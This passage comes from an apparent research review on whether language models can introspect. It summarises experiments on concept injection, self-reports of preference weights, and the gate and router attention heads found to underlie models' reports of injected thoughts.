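where P is the probability the model gives to a sentence. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If the models introspected, their answers should have followed their own probabilities more closely than those of a near-twin. They didn't, although both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence. A model's answers and its own probabilities agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So "asking the natives", as Quine put it, would have told a linguist something about English but little about the knowledge these models use when they write.

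In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) got a more positive result. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 invented people, each buying one kind of thing, such as a fridge or a holiday. Every option had five attributes, and each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Someone choosing a washing machine, for example, might give noise a weight of −60 and capacity a weight of 40. A machine that is halfway up the range for noise and 90% of the way up for capacity would score −30 + 36 = 6. This person would prefer it to one at 20% for noise and 30% for capacity, which would score −12 + 12 = 0. The training data included 5,000 choices per person but never the weights.

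When the researchers asked the models in a new conversation how much weight they gave each attribute, the models' answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The reports of the original, untrained models were almost unrelated to those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so guesswork can't explain the result. Some training to report their weights accurately raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on kinds of choices that this training had not covered. It also helped the models report preferences that the researchers had not given them.

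However, Plunkett and colleagues point out that training on the choices may also have stored separate facts about these preferences in the model. Its reports would then draw on those facts, not on the process that makes its choices.

### Injected thoughts

Concept injection avoids this problem, since nobody could have trained the model to predict what researchers will inject. Lindsey told a model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. While the model answered, Lindsey used steering to add the pattern for a concept, such as bread.

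Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, neither model claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. A "yes" from these models therefore multiplies the odds of an injection by at least 6 or 7. A "no" is much weaker evidence, because the models missed most injections.

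The question is yes-or-no because the pattern for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely but has no obvious connection with "yes". As a control, Lindsey also injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no, and Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often. Smaller models may fail this control. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) report in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that an injection in Llama-3.1-8B makes "yes" more likely whatever the question is. They therefore recommend asking the model which of several sentences researchers have tampered with.

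In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model's answer described the word as an accident. When the researchers also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activations, its answer described the word as intended. This second answer is false, but it is good evidence of grounding because the answer changed with the earlier activations while the text stayed the same.

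In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of trials and named the right concept in at most 14%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 and 50 trials respectively.

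Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 3,542 were "apple", and the wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things. They should have resembled the injected concept if the model could detect even roughly what the injection was about. With injections at one layer, "apple" and other wrong answers appeared about 12 words into the reply and correct ones after about 43. When the researchers stopped injecting before the reply began, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but for injections at middle and later layers it named the right concept much less often.

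Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then has to find a concept to name. If the injection of a concept such as bread continues during the reply, it pushes the model towards talking about bread, which can produce the right answer without any insight into its own state. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own judgements.

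Lederman and Mahowald's controls also make the detection itself look less impressive. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that researchers had injected a thought into another model as into itself. At a layer where it distinguished itself from other models, it still reported in 29% of trials that it felt as if it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real, because Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims.

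### An injection or just something odd?

Singh and colleagues examined two kinds of experiment. One tests whether a model can learn to predict labels computed from its own activations. For example, Ji-An and colleagues took short descriptions of actions, such as telling a baby "I loved her" or "I hated her", and measured how far the model's activations for each one pointed in a certain direction. They used this measure to sort the descriptions into two groups, then showed the model several hundred labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, apparently because it could detect its own activations.

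But the model might have learned the labels from the descriptions. If the direction separates ethical from unethical actions, the model only has to recognise which actions are unethical. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the network's initial embeddings of the words, before any layer had processed them, and these predicted the labels as well as the model did or better. When they used an arbitrary direction unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

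They found the same in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues of prompts that contradict what a model has learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly its activations favoured each answer. A probe given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the model or better.

Concept injection passes this test because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues object that "someone changed my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added a "gaslight" condition, which has no injection but a prompt full of lines such as "You are obsessed with X."

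Four of the five open models tested often classified gaslight prompts as injections. The fifth, Qwen2.5-72B, hardly ever reported an injection of any kind. Gemma-3-27B reported one in 11% of trials with a real injection and in 48% of trials with a gaslight prompt. If both kinds of trial are equally common, its reports of an injection are more than four times as likely to come from a trial with a gaslight prompt as from one with a real injection.

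The models had to choose between "injected thought" and "nothing", and a prompt demanding an obsession is arguably closer to the first. Singh and colleagues therefore also offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. In one version of this test, Llama-3.1-70B classified real injections correctly 40% of the time and as prompt manipulations 38% of the time. It did a little better with the gaslight prompts, classifying 28% as manipulations and 17% as injections, but it classified most of them as normal.

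Nobody outside Anthropic can run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey studied. When Lindsey injected a concept while the models processed an unrelated sentence, they could name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly, so they don't simply treat injected patterns as text. But this doesn't show that they could distinguish an injected obsession from one that a prompt suggested.

### Gates and routers

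In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced how such reports come about. They gave models a list of ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only the first word of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on text it had already written.

| Model | Names the right position | Says "none" when there is no injection |
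|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. These averages overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary search through the vocabulary. Llama also gave many false alarms, especially when the labels were in random order.

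Zou and colleagues then found 32 attention heads in the middle layers of each model, about 3 or 4% of all its heads, that influence whether the model reports a change. They call these gate heads. Copying the outputs of gate heads from a run with an injection into a run without one makes the model name a position more often, and copying in the other direction makes it answer "none" more often. One or two router heads in a later layer influence which position the model names.

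To show that the gate heads and router heads have different functions, the researchers injected a concept at one word in the first run and at a different word in the second. They then copied the gate heads' outputs from the first run and the router heads' outputs from the second into a third run with no injection. Across all such combinations, the models output the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in only 3 to 5%. When the gate heads kept their normal outputs, the models tended to output "none" even if the router heads carried information about an injection.

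In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) had found a similar two-stage process in Gemma-3-27B, using Lindsey's open question instead of ten positions. Features that they also call gates promote the answer "No" by default. An injection activates many other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to the values they have without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model named the concept when made to guess fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detecting and identifying are separate.

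The two studies disagree about which parts of the model are responsible. Macar and colleagues located their gates in the multilayer perceptrons, and switching off whole layers of attention heads made little difference. Zou and colleagues object that this account relies on a separately trained approximation of the model, which may not match the model's real computation. The tasks also differ. Naming one of ten positions requires attention heads to carry information from that position to the answer.

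Macar and colleagues also examined when the ability develops. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, reliable detection appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training to refuse requests seems to suppress detection. When the researchers removed the direction that produces refusals from Gemma, detection at a moderate strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. They suspect that refusal training makes models more likely to produce denials of having thoughts. If so, the answer "I don't notice anything" may reflect a model's training more than its activations.

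Locating an injection may be easier than these experiments suggest. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked a version of OLMo without assistant training which of nine sentences they had tampered with. With the best settings, it was right 89.6% of the time, and a linear probe on its activations was right 99.1% of the time. The probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights (37% against 11%). An injection leaves a trace that spreads even through an untrained network, so the model only has to learn to use it. OLMo had no option to answer "none", so it needed something like the router but not the gate. That may be why it succeeded, although models without assistant training fail at detection.

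The probe also complicates the idea of privileged access. OLMo's reports about the injection are more accurate than the guesses of an observer who sees only its text. But an observer who can read its activations can do better than OLMo using a simple probe and only the first 25 of its 64 layers. Song, Lederman and colleagues' standard doesn't allow the observer any special knowledge. By that standard, OLMo has no privileged access unless the examples used to train the probe count as special knowledge.

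### Does the mechanism discredit the report?

Zou and colleagues reply to Singh and colleagues that detecting an anomaly can itself count as introspection. They argue that it meets Lindsey's criteria if the anomaly is inside the model and the report depends on it through an internal route without being a direct translation of it into words. They take the gate heads as evidence that the report isn't a direct translation, since the model can contain information about the position and still answer "none".

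This conclusion seems premature. A burglar alarm with a switch between the sensor and the bell also has information that doesn't always reach the bell, but the switch doesn't make the alarm represent its own sensor. The gate heads show that the process has two stages, but it could still work the way this alarm does.

A mechanistic explanation of a report doesn't make the report worthless. Hormones and nerve signals explain why people say they are hungry, and people who say so are usually right. A mechanism discredits a report if it shows that the model would have said the same thing whatever its inner state, as Claude 3.5 Haiku might have said "I carried the one" whatever method it had used to add. The experiments on gates show that Gemma-3-27B's reports of injections do depend on its inner state, because restoring the gates to normal removes most of those reports.

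The mechanism limits how much of the report we should believe. "I detect an injected thought about bread" claims that something is unusual, that it came from outside and that it concerns bread. The circuits support the claim that something is unusual. The gaslight experiment gives us little reason to trust open models about its origin, and the apple results give us little reason to trust them about its content.

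Singh and colleagues suggest three ways to tell a monitor from an alarm. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality. Other processes should use it, for example to make the model more cautious. And it should vary independently of simple cues such as the size of the activations. On the last criterion, Zou and colleagues report that random patterns of the same size as the concepts produced no more reports than no injection. They conclude that the mechanism responds to what researchers inject, not merely to the presence of an injection. But they compared unselected random patterns with concepts chosen for working well. By contrast, OLMo must have located at least 79% of the random patterns in Rubin and colleagues' experiment, since these made up half of the injections and it got 89.6% right overall.

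None of these experiments tests whether detecting an injection makes a model more careful in the rest of its work. If the state only ever leads to the answer "yes", it has only one of Stich's two marks of belief, because the model can report it but draws no further conclusions from it.

The experiment with invented shoppers better shows how a true report comes about. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated it with the open model Qwen3-32B at two stages of training. At the earlier stage, the model already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the weights behind its choices and the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. At the later stage, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

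The researchers removed the effects of training layer by layer and found that the later model stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. They suspected that the parts of the network that put preferences into words can use them only if they are available early enough. So they restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the smaller Qwen3-14B, which normally never learns to report accurately. Its reports became much more accurate.

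They then trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns of contributions to the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means the same pattern. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but in the inaccurate ones it depended most on layer 49, where the preference probably came too late for the report to use.

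This is evidence that the accurate models do more than look up a separate description of themselves, though a similarity of 0.34 doesn't rule out that they partly do this. Their reports seem to be true at least partly because the models use the same stored preferences for reporting and choosing.
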